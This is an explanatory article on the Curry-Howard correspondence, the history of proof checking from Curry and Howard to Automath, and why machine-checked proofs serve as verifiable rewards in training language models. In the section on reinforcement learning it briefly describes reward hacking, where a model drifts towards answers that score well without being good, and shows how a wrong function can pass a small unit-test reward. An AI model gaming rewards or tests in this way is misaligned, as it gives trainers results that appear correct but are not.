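# The Curry-Howard correspondence and why machine-checked proofs can serve as rewards for AI

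## Proofs, types, programs and rewards: the basic ideas

The Curry-Howard correspondence links logic and computer programming. A mathematical statement corresponds to a type, which describes what kind of thing a piece of a program is, and a proof of the statement corresponds to a program. The logician Haskell Curry noticed a first version in 1934, and the logician William Howard worked out a fuller one in 1969. Several programs that mathematicians now use to check proofs, including Lean and Rocq, are based on the correspondence. In recent years, AI developers have also used such proof checkers to train models. A model writes a proof, the checker accepts or rejects it, and the model receives a reward if the proof is accepted.

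### Formal proofs and proof assistants

Mathematicians write ordinary proofs for one another, leaving out routine steps and relying on the reader to supply much of the background. A formal proof includes every step. In *Formal Proof* (2008), the mathematician Thomas Hales defines it as a proof in which every inference goes back to the axioms, the statements a system takes as its starting points, with no appeal to intuition.

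Hales's smallest example is a proof that 1 + 1 = 2. Write S(n) for the number that comes after n. By definition 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(1). Addition has two rules: n + 0 = n, and n + S(m) = S(n + m). The proof is then a single line:

1 + 1 = 1 + S(0) = S(1 + 0) = S(1) = 2

The first step replaces the second 1 with its definition. The next step applies the second rule of addition, the third applies the first rule, and the last uses the definition of 2. A reader who has no idea what numbers are can check the proof by comparing each step with the rule that permits it, and so can a machine.

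Even careful mathematicians skip steps without noticing. Euclid's first proposition constructs an equilateral triangle from two circles, each passing through the other's centre. Euclid assumes that the circles meet, but none of his axioms guarantees it. Modern proofs can also be very long. Hales mentions one of 1,728 pages and says he would be lucky to finish it in a year. Writing out every step formally makes a proof longer still, and the French group of mathematicians who published under the name Bourbaki called doing this for mathematics as a whole "absolutely unrealizable". They were probably right about doing it by hand. Hales cites a calculation that the number 1, written out fully in Bourbaki's basic symbols, takes more than four trillion of them.

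Computers and more economical systems of axioms made the project practical. Hales (2014), in *Developments in Formal Proofs*, describes a proof assistant as interactive software in which people write proof scripts that the computer can verify from the rules of logic and the axioms. Lean's tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, distinguishes finding a proof from verifying one. Automated provers concentrate on finding proofs, which often makes them somewhat less reliable, while proof assistants require a justification for every step.

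*Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), a set of lecture notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, describes the resulting design as "a small trusted checker facing potentially untrusted search". The checker examines only the finished proof, so its verdict is the same whether the proof came from a person, an automated routine, or a language model that guesses badly most of the time. This is why people who train language models took an interest.

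### Types, and two things to do with a program

In programming, a function takes an input and returns an output. Its type specifies the kind of input and the kind of output. A function from whole numbers to whole numbers has the type Int → Int, and the notation 7 : Int means that 7 is a whole number. Here is a function in the programming language Python, followed by a mistake.

```
def double(n: int) -> int:
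    return 2 * n

double("4")
```

The first line declares that `double` takes a whole number (`int`) and returns one. The last line passes it text instead, because the quotation marks make the 4 a character rather than a number. Programmers easily make this mistake because Python's command for reading what a user types returns text even when the user types a number. The documentation of mypy, a tool that checks types in Python programs, opens with an example of this kind of mistake.

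Type checking mechanically tests whether each expression has the type that the program declares for it. Mypy reads the four lines without running them, finds text where the declaration requires a whole number, and reports an error. According to mypy's *Getting started*, the programmer can ignore the error and run the program anyway.

If the programmer does, Python evaluates the expression, which means working through it step by step to a result. It puts "4" in the place of n and computes 2 * "4". In Python, multiplying a text by a number repeats the text, so the result is "44". Nothing crashes and no warning appears, so running the program does not reveal the mistake that the check detected.

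Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, has separate commands for checking an expression's type and for evaluating it. The textbook *Functional Programming in Lean* shows both on the expression 1 − 2. `#check` reports that the expression is an integer, without doing the subtraction. `#eval` does the subtraction and reports −1. If the programmer asks for natural numbers instead (0, 1, 2 and so on), `#eval` reports 0, because subtraction on that type stops at zero. Both versions have a correct type, so the type checker reports no error even if the programmer expected −1 from the second. A successful check establishes that the expression has the stated type, but the programmer may still have stated the wrong one.

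Evaluation simplifies an expression step by step, as in arithmetic. In Lean's example, 2 × (3 + 1) becomes 2 × 4, which becomes 8. Each run covers only one input. Type checking is more general. When mypy accepts the definition of `double`, it has checked that the function returns a whole number for every whole-number input. But the type Int → Int doesn't specify which number, so a function that always returns 0 has the same type. Lean's types can specify much more, for instance that a sorting function returns a rearrangement of the list it received, and they are expressive enough to state theorems.

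The difference between checking a program and evaluating it is central to this subject. "Running a proof" can mean that a computer checks the proof, or that it evaluates the proof as a program to get its output. An AI system's reward comes from the check, and usually the proof is never evaluated. The two activities overlap somewhat, since a checker must do some calculation itself, if only to confirm that 1 + 1 and 2 are the same number. But software can keep them quite separate. According to the tutorial chapter *Basic Programming*, the evaluator in an older version of Lean ignored types entirely.

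### Reinforcement learning and verifiable rewards

A language model produces text piece by piece, and a very large set of adjustable numbers determines how likely each piece is. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, summarises the method as sampling several answers to each of many questions, shifting the model towards the correct ones, and repeating this with the same questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times. The method doesn't need worked solutions, but the model must succeed occasionally, because a reward that records only pass or fail gives it no direction when every attempt fails, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic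 RL for Provably Correct Code*.

No simple program can compute how clear or helpful an explanation of an idea from economics is. To score such answers, developers collect human judgments and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Its predictions are approximate, and the model being trained tends to drift towards answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes reward hacking as easier against a learned scorer than against a fixed computation.

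A verifiable reward is a score that comes from such a computation, in which a program checks the output without a human or learned judge. In Lambert's simplest example, the model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A few lines of code extract the final answer from the model's response, compare it with 77, and award 1 for a match. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on mathematics and coding problems with such rewards, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. Lambert names R1 and OpenAI's o1 as the first models to use the approach successfully, and the rest of the industry soon followed.

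Comparing with a stored answer does not work for code, because many different programs can do the same job correctly. Lambert, who was in the group that coined the term, recalls that the method's name was originally going to include "ground truth". "Verifiable" is broader because it also covers tasks where a checking program can recognise a right answer that nobody wrote down beforehand.

For code, the usual checking program is a set of unit tests. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct one. In Lambert's example, the task is to write a function that computes the Fibonacci numbers (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, each the sum of the two before it). The tests check that the function returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. The reward is 1 if all three tests pass and 0 otherwise. Some developers instead give partial credit in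 proportion to the number of tests passed.

Unit tests evaluate a program, so they check only the inputs someone chose. A function that returns 55 for input 10 and returns every other input unchanged passes all three of Lambert's tests and earns full reward, but it is wrong on every input except 0, 1, 5 and 10.

A proof assistant's verdict is also a verifiable reward. A theorem, like a programming task, may have many correct solutions, and the checker can recognise a correct proof without a reference solution. Freer and Subramanian stress that the signal is unambiguous, since the checker either accepts a proof or rejects it. In Lean, the verdict comes from type checking, and an accepted proof of a statement about all numbers covers every one of them.

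### The correspondence, and two questions about it

In the Curry-Howard correspondence, every proposition (a statement that one might prove or refute) corresponds to a type, and every proof of the proposition corresponds to a program of that type. Checking the proof is then the same as type checking the program, and simplifying the proof by cutting out its detours is the same as evaluating the program.

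Quanta Magazine's *The Deep Link Equating Math Proofs and Computer Programs* illustrates the correspondence with the proposition "If it's raining, then the ground is wet", which becomes the type Raining → GroundIsWet. A program of that type is a function that takes any proof that it is raining and returns a proof that the ground is wet. Writing such a function proves the proposition. The correspondence also matches simplifying a proof with evaluating a program, and Philip Wadler's survey *Propositions as Types* treats this match as what makes the correspondence more than a relabelling.

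This raises two questions. The first is what it means to treat a proof as a program. People write ordinary programs to run them. The tutorial *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* explains that for a proof in Lean, it typically matters only that the proof exists, and that any other proof of the same theorem would do as well. Someone may therefore write and check a proof but never run it, which leaves open what the proof would compute if it were run and whether the result would be worth having.

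The second question is whether the correspondence explains why an accepted proof makes a good reward. One appealing argument is that it does, because training needs a mechanical and definite verdict, and the correspondence turns proof checking into type checking, which gives one. The lecture *A general introduction to type theory* credits this idea with making the question "is this a proof?" decidable.

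Proof assistants that don't rely on the Curry-Howard correspondence can also check proofs mechanically. HOL Light, the one Hales describes in most detail, has types for numbers and functions but does not treat a proof as a program whose type is the theorem. Instead, it allows new theorems to be produced only from its ten rules of inference, its three axioms, new definitions and existing theorems. If this works as well as type checking, the usefulness of proofs as rewards must come partly from formal proof in general, or from the small size of the checkers. Both designs check a proof only against its formal statement. Freer and Subramanian warn that a proof can be perfectly correct for a statement that differs from the one its author meant.

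## 1934 to 1969: Curry and Howard find one set of rules for proofs and programs

In the 1920s and 1930s, before electronic computers existed, some mathematicians already described proofs in a way that makes them sound like programs. These were the intuitionists, followers of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a proof must be a construction that someone could carry out. Arend Heyting and Andrey Kolmogorov worked out what this means for each logical connective ("and", "or", "implies", "not"). Logicians call the result the Brouwer-Heyting-Kolmogorov reading:

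- A proof of "A and B" is a proof of A together with a proof of B.
- A proof of "A or B" is a proof of one of the two, with an indication of which.
- A proof of "A implies B" is a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.
- Falsehood has no proof, and "not A" means "A implies falsehood".

A proof that n is even can be a number k with n = 2k. For the statement "if n is even, then n² is even", the method takes k and returns 2k², because n² = 4k² = 2 × 2k². For n = 6, it takes 3 and returns 18, and n² = 36 = 2 × 18.

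The rule for "or" is stricter than the one most mathematicians use. Wadler illustrates it in *Propositions as Types* with Gilbert and Sullivan's *The Gondoliers*, whose heroine learns that she is married to one of two gondoliers, but nobody can say which. An intuitionist would not accept that she is married to one or the other until someone identified the husband. The correspondence did not originally cover classical logic, the usual logic of mathematics, which has no such requirement.

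This reading explains what a proof is but gives no mechanical test for one. Confirming that a method works would apparently require trying it on every possible proof of A.

### Curry's combinators

Haskell Curry came to the subject from the study of functions. He worked on combinatory logic, a notation that builds functions out of a few basic ones, called combinators, without using variables. Two combinators are enough:

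```
K x y   = x
S f g x = f x (g x)
```

K takes two inputs, one after the other, and returns the first. S takes two functions and an input x. It applies f to x, which gives another function, and applies that function to the result of g x. In December 1928 Curry had the idea of assigning types to such functions, which he hoped would help to keep paradoxes out of his system of logic. In modern notation the two types are:

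```
K : A → (B → A)
S : (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
```

In 1934 Curry pointed out that if the arrow is read as "implies", the types of K and S become axioms of implication that logicians already used. The type of K, for example, becomes "A implies (B implies A)". Every intuitionistic theorem about implication alone follows from these two axioms by modus ponens, which lets one conclude B from "A implies B" and A. Applying a function to an input follows the same pattern, since a function of type A → B and an input of type A give a result of type B. These theorems are therefore exactly the types of the functions that can be built from K and S.

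The theorem "A implies A" shows how this works. It is not one of the axioms, so it needs a proof, even though it looks obvious.

```
S     : (A → ((B → A) → A)) → ((A → (B → A)) → (A → A))
K     : A → ((B → A) → A)
S K   : (A → (B → A)) → (A → A)
K     : A → (B → A)
S K K : A → A
```

The formulas to the right of the colons form a five-line proof that uses the axioms three times and modus ponens twice. The terms to the left build a program, S K K. It returns any input x unchanged, because S K K x becomes K x (K x), which is x.

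Curry returned to the subject in a 1958 book with Robert Feys. According to Ansten Klev's chapter *Propositions as Types*, Curry and Feys proved the match between types and theorems of implication. They also noted that the rules for defining and applying functions parallel the rules for proving and using an implication.

### Howard's notes

William Howard was trying to solve a different problem, which he recalls in a letter printed in the appendix to Wadler's *Propositions as Types*. The logician Georg Kreisel wanted an ordinary mathematical definition of Brouwer's constructions. Under the obvious definition, F is a construction of "A implies B" if, whenever X is a construction of A, F applied to X is a construction of B. This is circular because it uses "if" to explain "implies". In the summer of 1966, Howard remembered a talk by Curry about the types of combinators and saw that he could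 avoid this circularity by giving F a type based on how it was built.

This also provides the missing mechanical test. F has only finitely many parts, so a person or a machine can check each part against the rule for building it, instead of trying F on every proof of A, which nobody can do.

Howard used two systems from the 1930s and 1940s. One was the lambda calculus of the American logician Alonzo Church, a notation for functions in which λx. b means "the function that takes x and returns b". The Python function `double` from the previous section would be λn. 2 × n. Church first used the notation in a logic that turned out to be inconsistent, and later added types to repair it. The other system was natural deduction, which Gerhard Gentzen had published at the age of 25. Gentzen gave each connective two kinds of rule. Introduction rules are used to prove a statement containing the connective,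 and elimination rules are used to draw conclusions from such a statement.

Howard (1969), in *The formulae-as-types notion of construction*, proved that every derivation in the logic of implication gives a term of the typed lambda calculus, and every term gives a derivation. Such a term, called a proof term, is a complete proof written as an expression in a programming language. Howard then added terms for "and", "or" and falsehood. Howard's notes began with the sequent calculus, another of Gentzen's systems. He later credited the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf with pointing out that Howard's treatment of "and" and "not" suited natural deduction better, and most modern accounts use natural deduction. In the table, A × B is the type of pairs, A + B is the type of tagged alternatives, and ⊥ is the empty type.

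| Step in a proof | Step in building a program |
|---|---|
| Assume A | Take a variable x : A |
| Having derived B from the assumption A, conclude "A implies B" | From b : B, which may contain x : A, form λx. b : A → B |
| From "A implies B" and A, conclude B (modus ponens) | From f : A → B and a : A, form f a : B |
| From A and B, conclude "A and B" | From a : A and b : B, form ⟨a, b⟩ : A × B |
| From "A and B", conclude A, or conclude B | From p : A × B, form first p : A, or second p : B |
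| From A, or from B, conclude "A or B" | From a : A, form left a : A + B; from b : B, form right b : A + B |
| From "A or B", a derivation of C from A, and a derivation of C from B, conclude C | From e : A + B and a program of type C for each alternative, form a program that reads the tag of e and runs the matching one |
| Falsehood has no introduction rule | No rule constructs a member of ⊥ |
| From falsehood, conclude any C | From e : ⊥, form absurd e : C |

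An assumption stays open until an introduction rule closes it. After deriving B from A, one can conclude "A implies B", which no longer depends on A. The matching step in the program is to write λx, which turns the free variable x into the input of a function. A complete proof has no open assumptions, and the matching program has no free variables.

The tags "left" and "right" matter most when both alternatives have the same type. If Int + Int stands for a price in dollars or a price in euros, then left 3 and right 3 are different values, even though both contain 3. In a proof of "A or B", the tag indicates which of the two is proved, as the intuitionists required.

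"Not A" needs no row of its own, since it is the function type A → ⊥. For example, the following program proves that A and "not A" cannot both hold:

```
λp. (second p) (first p) : (A × (A → ⊥)) → ⊥
```

It takes a pair, whose second part is a function from A to the empty type, and applies that function to the first part.

The second half of Howard's notes extends the method to arithmetic and to statements beginning "for all numbers". Such statements need types that mention particular numbers, which are now called dependent types.

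### One proof, written as a program

A short proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" corresponds to a program that takes a pair and swaps its two parts.

```
1.  z : A × B                                      assumption
2.  second z : B                                   from 1
3.  first z : A                                    from 1
4.  ⟨second z, first z⟩ : B × A                    from 2 and 3
5.  λz. ⟨second z, first z⟩ : (A × B) → (B × A)    from 4, closing 1
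```

The parts to the right of the colons, with × read as "and", are Gentzen's proof. Assume "A and B". Then B holds, and A holds, so "B and A" holds. Therefore "A and B" implies "B and A". The left-hand side of line 5 records the whole argument, and a checker can reconstruct the other four lines from it. The difference between the two orders is easier to see in the program than in the logic, where "A and B" and "B and A" sound like the same thing. If A is the type of numbers and B the type of texts, the program turns ⟨7, "seven"⟩ into ⟨"seven", 7⟩.

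Now suppose the author forgets to swap, but still claims the same type for the program.

```
1.  z : A × B                       assumption
2.  first z : A                     from 1
3.  second z : B                    from 1
4.  ⟨first z, second z⟩ : B × A     error
```

The first three lines are correct. In line 4, the pairing rule can produce something of type B × A only if the first part has type B. Type checking fails because the first part is `first z`, which line 2 shows has type A. In the proof, the same mistake would be to offer a proof of A where the argument needs a proof of B. The checker finds the error without evaluating the program on any pair.

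The faulty program has the type (A × B) → (A × B), so it is a correct proof of a different, less interesting statement. If A and B are both Int, the type of whole numbers, the two types become identical, and the checker accepts the faulty program, which returns ⟨3, 5⟩ without swapping the numbers. Like Int → Int in the previous section, the type (Int × Int) → (Int × Int) does not specify which result the programmer wants.

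### Removing a detour is a step of evaluation

The correspondence covers what one can do with proofs and programs as well as how one writes them. A proof takes a detour when it introduces a connective and then immediately eliminates it. Gentzen had shown that one can rework any proof in his systems to remove its detours, and in 1965 the Swedish logician Dag Prawitz gave rules for doing this directly in natural deduction.

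For example, someone might prove A, prove B, combine them into "A and B", and then conclude A. The proof of A was enough by itself, and the rest can go. Detours through an implication are more common in practice. A mathematician proves a lemma "A implies B", proves A separately, and concludes B. To remove the detour, one goes through the proof of the lemma and inserts the proof of A wherever the lemma used A as an assumption. The two simplifications look like this in lambda calculus:

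```
first ⟨a, b⟩   becomes   a
(λx. b) a      becomes   b, with a in place of every x
```

These are the ordinary rules for running a program. The first takes a part out of a pair. The second calls a function by replacing the variable with the input, as Python replaced n with "4" when it evaluated `double("4")`.

Applying the swap to a given pair ⟨a, b⟩ takes three steps:

```
(λz. ⟨second z, first z⟩) ⟨a, b⟩
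⟨second ⟨a, b⟩, first ⟨a, b⟩⟩
⟨b, first ⟨a, b⟩⟩
⟨b, a⟩
```

The top line is a roundabout proof of "B and A" from A and B. It joins A and B into "A and B", then uses the theorem about swapping. Calling the function removes the theorem and puts the proof of "A and B" in both places where the theorem used its assumption. This leaves two smaller detours, since each copy joins A and B only to take one of them out again. The remaining steps remove these detours, and the last line proves "B and A" directly from B and A.

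All four lines have the type B × A. Evaluating a term never changes its type, so simplifying a correct proof gives another correct proof of the same statement. The simplified proof can be longer than the original, because simplifying can copy a proof into several places.

### Why evaluation ends, and why that makes the logic consistent

Programs without types can run forever. An example from Church's original calculus is (λx. x x) (λx. x x), which takes a function that applies its input to itself and applies it to a copy of itself. One step of evaluation gives back the same expression, so evaluation never ends. The type rules exclude this program because `x x` cannot have a type. As the input, x would need some type A, and as the function, it would need the type A → B. These would have to be the same type, but no type is the same as a longer type that contains it.

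Excluding one example that runs forever does not prove that every evaluation ends. Alan Turing found a proof that every evaluation does end, which the logician Robin Gandy described in print only in 1980. In his letter in *Propositions as Types*, Howard calls it the proof that "just about anyone would think of". The proof depends on removing detours in the right order.

For functions and pairs, the argument depends on the size of each detour, meaning the number of connectives in the statement that it introduces and then eliminates. In the example above, the first detour went through "(A and B) implies (B and A)", which has three connectives. Removing it created two new detours, but each went through "A and B", which has one. New detours are always smaller than the one removed, because they go through a component of its statement. However, removing a detour can also insert a proof in several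 places, which copies any detours already inside that proof. Turing's order avoids copying the largest detours by choosing, among them, one whose inserted proof contains no other of that size. Each step then leaves fewer detours of the largest size. When none of that size remain, the same procedure removes those of the next size down, until there are no detours left. This shows that evaluation always ends if it follows this order. Other proofs show that in this calculus it ends in every order, and extend the result to "or" and falsehood.

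Logicians cared about this because it shows that the logic is consistent, meaning that it does not prove falsehood. If it did, there would be a program of type ⊥ with no free variables, and we could evaluate it until no step remained. The final result of a program without free variables is always something that an introduction rule builds: a function, a pair or a tagged value. It cannot be an unfinished operation such as `first c`, because c would then be a finished pair and there would be another step to take. No introduction rule builds anything of type ⊥, so the program cannot exist.

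A checker for an inconsistent logic would be useless, because anything follows from falsehood and so every statement would have an acceptable proof. Ordinary programming languages are inconsistent in this sense, since they let a function call itself without limit:

```
def f(x: int) -> str:
    return f(x)
```

A type checker accepts this definition because, if f returns text, the last line does too, as the declaration requires. But a call to f never produces any text, and the same trick gives a function between any two types. Read as logic, these functions prove that every statement implies every other. A language for proofs therefore has to restrict how a function may call itself. The drawback, as Wadler points out in *Propositions as Types*, is that a typed lambda calculus in which every program halts cannot define some functions that computers can compute.

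Evaluation matters even to people who never evaluate a proof, because the consistency argument depends on every evaluation ending. Once a logician has proved this for the whole system, nobody has to evaluate a proof to trust it.

Howard used the same reasoning for a large part of intuitionistic arithmetic. No fully evaluated term proves a false equation such as 0 = 1, so this arithmetic is consistent if every term can be fully evaluated. But proving that every term can be fully evaluated requires principles beyond this arithmetic, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Someone who doubts the arithmetic may doubt those principles too.

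### Who discovered what

Curry matched types with theorems of implication. Howard matched every proof with a term, covered the other connectives, extended the idea to arithmetic, and stated clearly that simplifying a proof and evaluating its term are the same process. How much of this was new is less clear than the usual summary suggests. After working out the details, Howard looked at Curry and Feys's book and was shocked to find that it already connected simplifying proofs with evaluating terms. He decided at the time that they had missed the full connection, but later thought he had underestimated them. He also credited the logician William Tait, who had noticed a similar match between proofs and terms by 1963 but regarded it as a sort of pun.

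Howard circulated the notes privately in 1969 and didn't publish them until 1980, in a volume for Curry's eightieth birthday. Kreisel and Gödel had judged that the notes did not solve the original problem of defining a construction. Howard agreed, and in the introduction to the printed version he called its notion of construction "certainly too crude" for that purpose.

Gentzen designed natural deduction to study proofs, and Church designed the typed lambda calculus for a purpose that Wadler's *Propositions as Types* calls unrelated. Three decades later, their rules turned out to be essentially identical. Wadler argues from this that when people in different fields arrive at the same system, it makes more sense to say they discovered it than that they devised it.

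The original case is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Church was also trying to build a logic, and Wadler concedes that the match is hardly surprising to anyone who thinks of proofs as the intuitionists did. Howard added pairs and tagged alternatives to the calculus himself, so that part of the match was deliberate. Later coincidences are better evidence. In the early 1970s, the logician Jean-Yves Girard and the computer scientist John Reynolds independently developed the same extension of the lambda calculus, Girard to study proofs and Reynolds to study programs. The logician Roger Hindley and the computer scientist Robin Milner also arrived independently at the same type system, which several programming languages now use.

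Other people came close to Howard's idea at about the same time. *Practical Foundations of Mathematics* also credits Joachim Lambek, Hans Läuchli, Bill Lawvere and the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. De Bruijn reached it independently while designing Automath, a language for writing mathematics that a computer could check. Howard, who died in March 2026 at the age of 99, recalled in his letter to Wadler that de Bruijn had once sent him a package of Automath material, probably in the 1970s. Howard did not reply, because a program that checked existing proofs didn't seem very interesting to him. He would have preferred one that proved new results.

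## 1967 to 1988: Checking proofs by machine, from Automath to the calculus of constructions

De Bruijn began the Automath project in Eindhoven in 1967 to check whole mathematics books by computer. Most theorems in a textbook are claims that something holds for all numbers, or that a number with some property exists. Expressing these claims as types requires dependent types, which Howard also needed for arithmetic, because "and", "or" and "implies" are not enough.

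### "For all" and "there exists" as types

Because a dependent type mentions a value, "proof that 6 is even" and "proof that 7 is even" are two different types, and only the first has any members. Write Nat for the type of natural numbers and P(n) for a statement about the number n. The two new kinds of statement then become:

```
for all n, P(n)         (n : Nat) → P(n)
there exists n, P(n)    (n : Nat) × P(n)
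```

The first is a type of functions. A proof of "for all n, P(n)" is a function that takes a number n and returns a proof of P(n). The Python function `double` returns a whole number for every input, but the type of this function's output depends on the input. If f is such a function, f 6 is a proof of P(6) and f 7 is a proof of P(7). When P doesn't mention n, this is an ordinary function type, so "implies" is a special case of "for all".

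The second is a type of pairs. A proof of "there exists n, P(n)" consists of a number, called the witness, and a proof that the number has the property P. For example, "6 is even" means there exists a k with 6 = 2 × k. The pair ⟨3, p⟩ proves it if p is a proof that 6 = 2 × 3. A pair starting with 4 would need a proof that 6 = 8, which doesn't exist.

### Induction is recursion

Mathematicians prove many statements about all natural numbers by induction. They prove such a statement for 0 (the base case) and prove that if it holds for a number m, it also holds for the next number, S(m) (the step). Under the correspondence, a proof by induction is a program that calls itself.

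The statement that 0 + n = n for all n needs a proof, even though it looks obvious. The rules of addition given earlier are n + 0 = n and n + S(m) = S(n + m). Which rule applies depends on the second number, so neither applies to 0 + n while n is unknown. The program below uses two tools for equations. For any x, `refl x` is a proof that x = x. If p is a proof that a = b, `next p` is a proof that S(a) = S(b).

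```
zero_add : (n : Nat) → (0 + n = n)
zero_add 0     =  refl 0
zero_add S(m)  =  next (zero_add m)
```

The second line is the base case, which has to prove 0 + 0 = 0. The first rule of addition turns 0 + 0 into 0, which leaves 0 = 0, and `refl 0` proves that.

The third line is the step, which has to prove 0 + S(m) = S(m). The second rule of addition turns the left side into S(0 + m). The program calls itself on m and gets a proof that 0 + m = m, and `next` turns this into a proof that S(0 + m) = S(m). Mathematicians call `zero_add m` the induction hypothesis.

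For n = 2, the program unfolds like this:

```
zero_add 2
next (zero_add 1)
next (next (zero_add 0))
next (next (refl 0))
```

The last line, read from the inside out, proves 0 + 0 = 0, then 0 + 1 = 1, then 0 + 2 = 2.

According to Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, the course text for a small teaching prover, the checker checks a proof by induction by examining the base case once and the step once, with m standing for any number. It doesn't need to unfold anything for 2 or any other number.

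The checker must also check that the recursion ends, which rules out circular definitions such as `zero_add n = zero_add n`. The recursion in the program above ends because each call is on a smaller number and so eventually reaches 0.

### Automath

De Bruijn had made his name in number theory and combinatorics, and had little interest in the foundations of mathematics. Dechesne and Nederpelt (2012), in *N.G. de Bruijn (1918–2012) and his Road to Automath*, describe one experience that led to the project. De Bruijn and a student were stuck on a lemma that was very hard to picture. He took a large sheet of paper, wrote the known formulas in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right, and worked from both ends. Almost every step followed from the shapes of the formulas, and he found the proof without needing to understand the concepts involved. He thought a computer could help with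 work of this kind.

He later thought that propositions as types, which he had reached independently of Curry and Howard, came to him from Heyting, a former colleague in Amsterdam, whose reading of "implies" the previous section described. In de Bruijn (1980), *A Survey of the Project Automath*, he argues that mathematicians already treat proofs as objects whenever they cite a theorem. His example is a theorem that begins "Let x be a real number", makes an assumption about x, continues "Let n be an integer", and makes an assumption about both. To apply it to the numbers q and 5, one has to supply four things: q, a proof (1) of the first assumption, 5, and a proof (2) of the second. In Automath this becomes a single line:

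```
Theorem 2 := Theorem 1 (q, (1), 5, (2))
```

The theorem is a function, and citing it means calling that function with arguments such as q and (1). The machine checks that q is a real number in exactly the same way as it checks that (1) is a proof of the first assumption.

An Automath text, or "book", consists of lines, and each line does one of three things. Van Benthem Jutting (1979) explains in *Checking Landau's "Grundlagen" in the Automath System* that a line's meaning depends on whether the type in it is an ordinary type or a proposition.

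| The line | With an ordinary type | With a proposition |
|---|---|---|
| introduces a name for use in the following lines | "Let x be a number" | "Assume A" |
| introduces a name without a definition | a basic object, such as the number 1 | an axiom |
| introduces a name with a definition | a defined object, such as 2 | a theorem with its proof |

Automath had no logic built in. Users could write down whichever axioms they accepted, so de Bruijn compared the language to a big restaurant that caters to every diet. Induction was also added as an axiom. Users could prove theorems with it, but an axiom has no definition, so a proof that used induction could not unfold as `zero_add 2` does.

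Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle and attended a course by de Bruijn in 1977, calls Automath the first implementation of propositions as types in *NG de Bruijn and AUTOMATH* (2021). But in a 2023 post, *Propositions as Types*, he writes that the pure principle proved unworkable in the earliest days of Automath, and that all the main proof assistants now distinguish propositions from types.

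In Van Benthem Jutting's account, an early version of the language did not distinguish propositions from other types. Users who wanted classical logic added the axiom that "not not A" implies A. This is harmless when A is a proposition, but when A is the type of numbers, the axiom turns a proof that the type is not empty into a particular number, although nothing in the proof determines which. This amounts to a form of the axiom of choice, which nobody had meant to assume. The group therefore gave propositions a separate label, `prop`, so that the axiom could apply to them alone. The correspondence between proofs and programs still held, because a proof was still an expression with a proposition as its type, and the same rules checked proofs and programs.

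### A textbook checked by computer

In 1968 the group decided to translate an entire book, Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, which starts from five axioms about the natural numbers and builds up the fractions, the real numbers and the complex numbers. Landau kept the same high level of detail throughout. In the preface he asks only that the reader can think logically and knows German.

Van Benthem Jutting's translation ran to 13,433 lines, or about 500 pages. The final run, on 18 October 1975, took two hours, including 42 minutes of checking. Some of Landau's arguments were hard to translate. In one proof he leaves several cases to the reader, but a machine needs every case written out. His proof that the terms of a sum can be put in any order takes 87 lines of German, and the translation takes 365. Even so, the later chapters were not systematically worse than the earlier ones.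 De Bruijn estimated that Automath made a text perhaps 10 or 20 times longer, and considered it very important that this factor stayed constant as the mathematics advanced.

The program that checked the book had a bug. Under certain conditions, it could confuse two variables with the same name and treat different expressions as equal. Peano Lab's text gives a simple example of this kind of error. Suppose a proof contains the formula "for all y, x = y", which means that every number equals x. If a program replaces x with another variable also named y, without distinguishing the two, the formula becomes "for all y, y = y", which is always true.

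De Bruijn had already found a way to avoid such confusion by replacing variable names with numbers that show where each variable was introduced. Two members of the group, Zandleven and Kornaat, wrote a new checker that used this method. In April 1977 it rechecked the whole book in 81 minutes and accepted it.

### The de Bruijn criterion

The second check was possible because the complete proofs still existed. In *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, Barendregt and Wiedijk made this a requirement for proof assistants and named it the de Bruijn criterion. A proof assistant meets it if a small, independent program can check its proofs. Even if a proof is enormous, the program only has to check that each step follows one of a few logical rules. Someone who distrusts the proof assistant can write such a program and run it on the stored proof.

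A checker should be small so that people can read it. Dechesne and Nederpelt say the Automath checker's code is a few pages long, compared with the 500 pages of proof. Peano Lab's checker has 234 lines. A short checker can still be wrong, as the 1975 program shows, but its errors are easier to find and the program is easier to replace.

Stored proofs can also outlast the software that first checked them. Guidi (2016), in *Verified Representations of Landau's "Grundlagen" in the lambda-delta Family*, used a program to translate van Benthem Jutting's text into newer systems, about forty years after it was first checked.

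### Checking a proof and finding one

At a conference in Versailles in 1968, de Bruijn noticed that most others working on reasoning by computer wanted the machine to find proofs. In his own project, the machine only had to check them, which is a much easier problem.

Automath checks whether an expression p has type A by a purely mechanical procedure. The checker goes through the parts of p and compares types. If two types look different, it can evaluate both and compare the results. Every evaluation ends, so the check ends too. De Bruijn warned that evaluating everything completely could take far too much work even for a short book, so the checkers used shortcuts. During the 1975 run, the program put an input into a function 6,014 times and replaced a name with its definition 20,063 times, or about two evaluation steps per line.

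Now suppose we have only A and want to know whether it has a proof. No algorithm can answer this for every statement about numbers. For any computer program, we can write the statement "there is a number k such that this program stops after k steps". If the program stops, we can prove the statement by writing out all the steps. If the program never stops, the statement is false, so it has no proof in a reliable logic. An algorithm that could always determine whether a proof exists could therefore determine whether any given program stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

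A computer can still search for proofs by giving the checker every possible text in order of length. This search will eventually find a proof if the statement has one, though it may take too long to be practical, and it will never end if there is no proof. The logician D. T. van Daalen, in an appendix to van Benthem Jutting's book, concluded that users would have to supply the proofs along with the theorems.

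Rewards from a proof checker depend on proofs being easier to check than to find, since the model must find the proof and the checker only has to check it.

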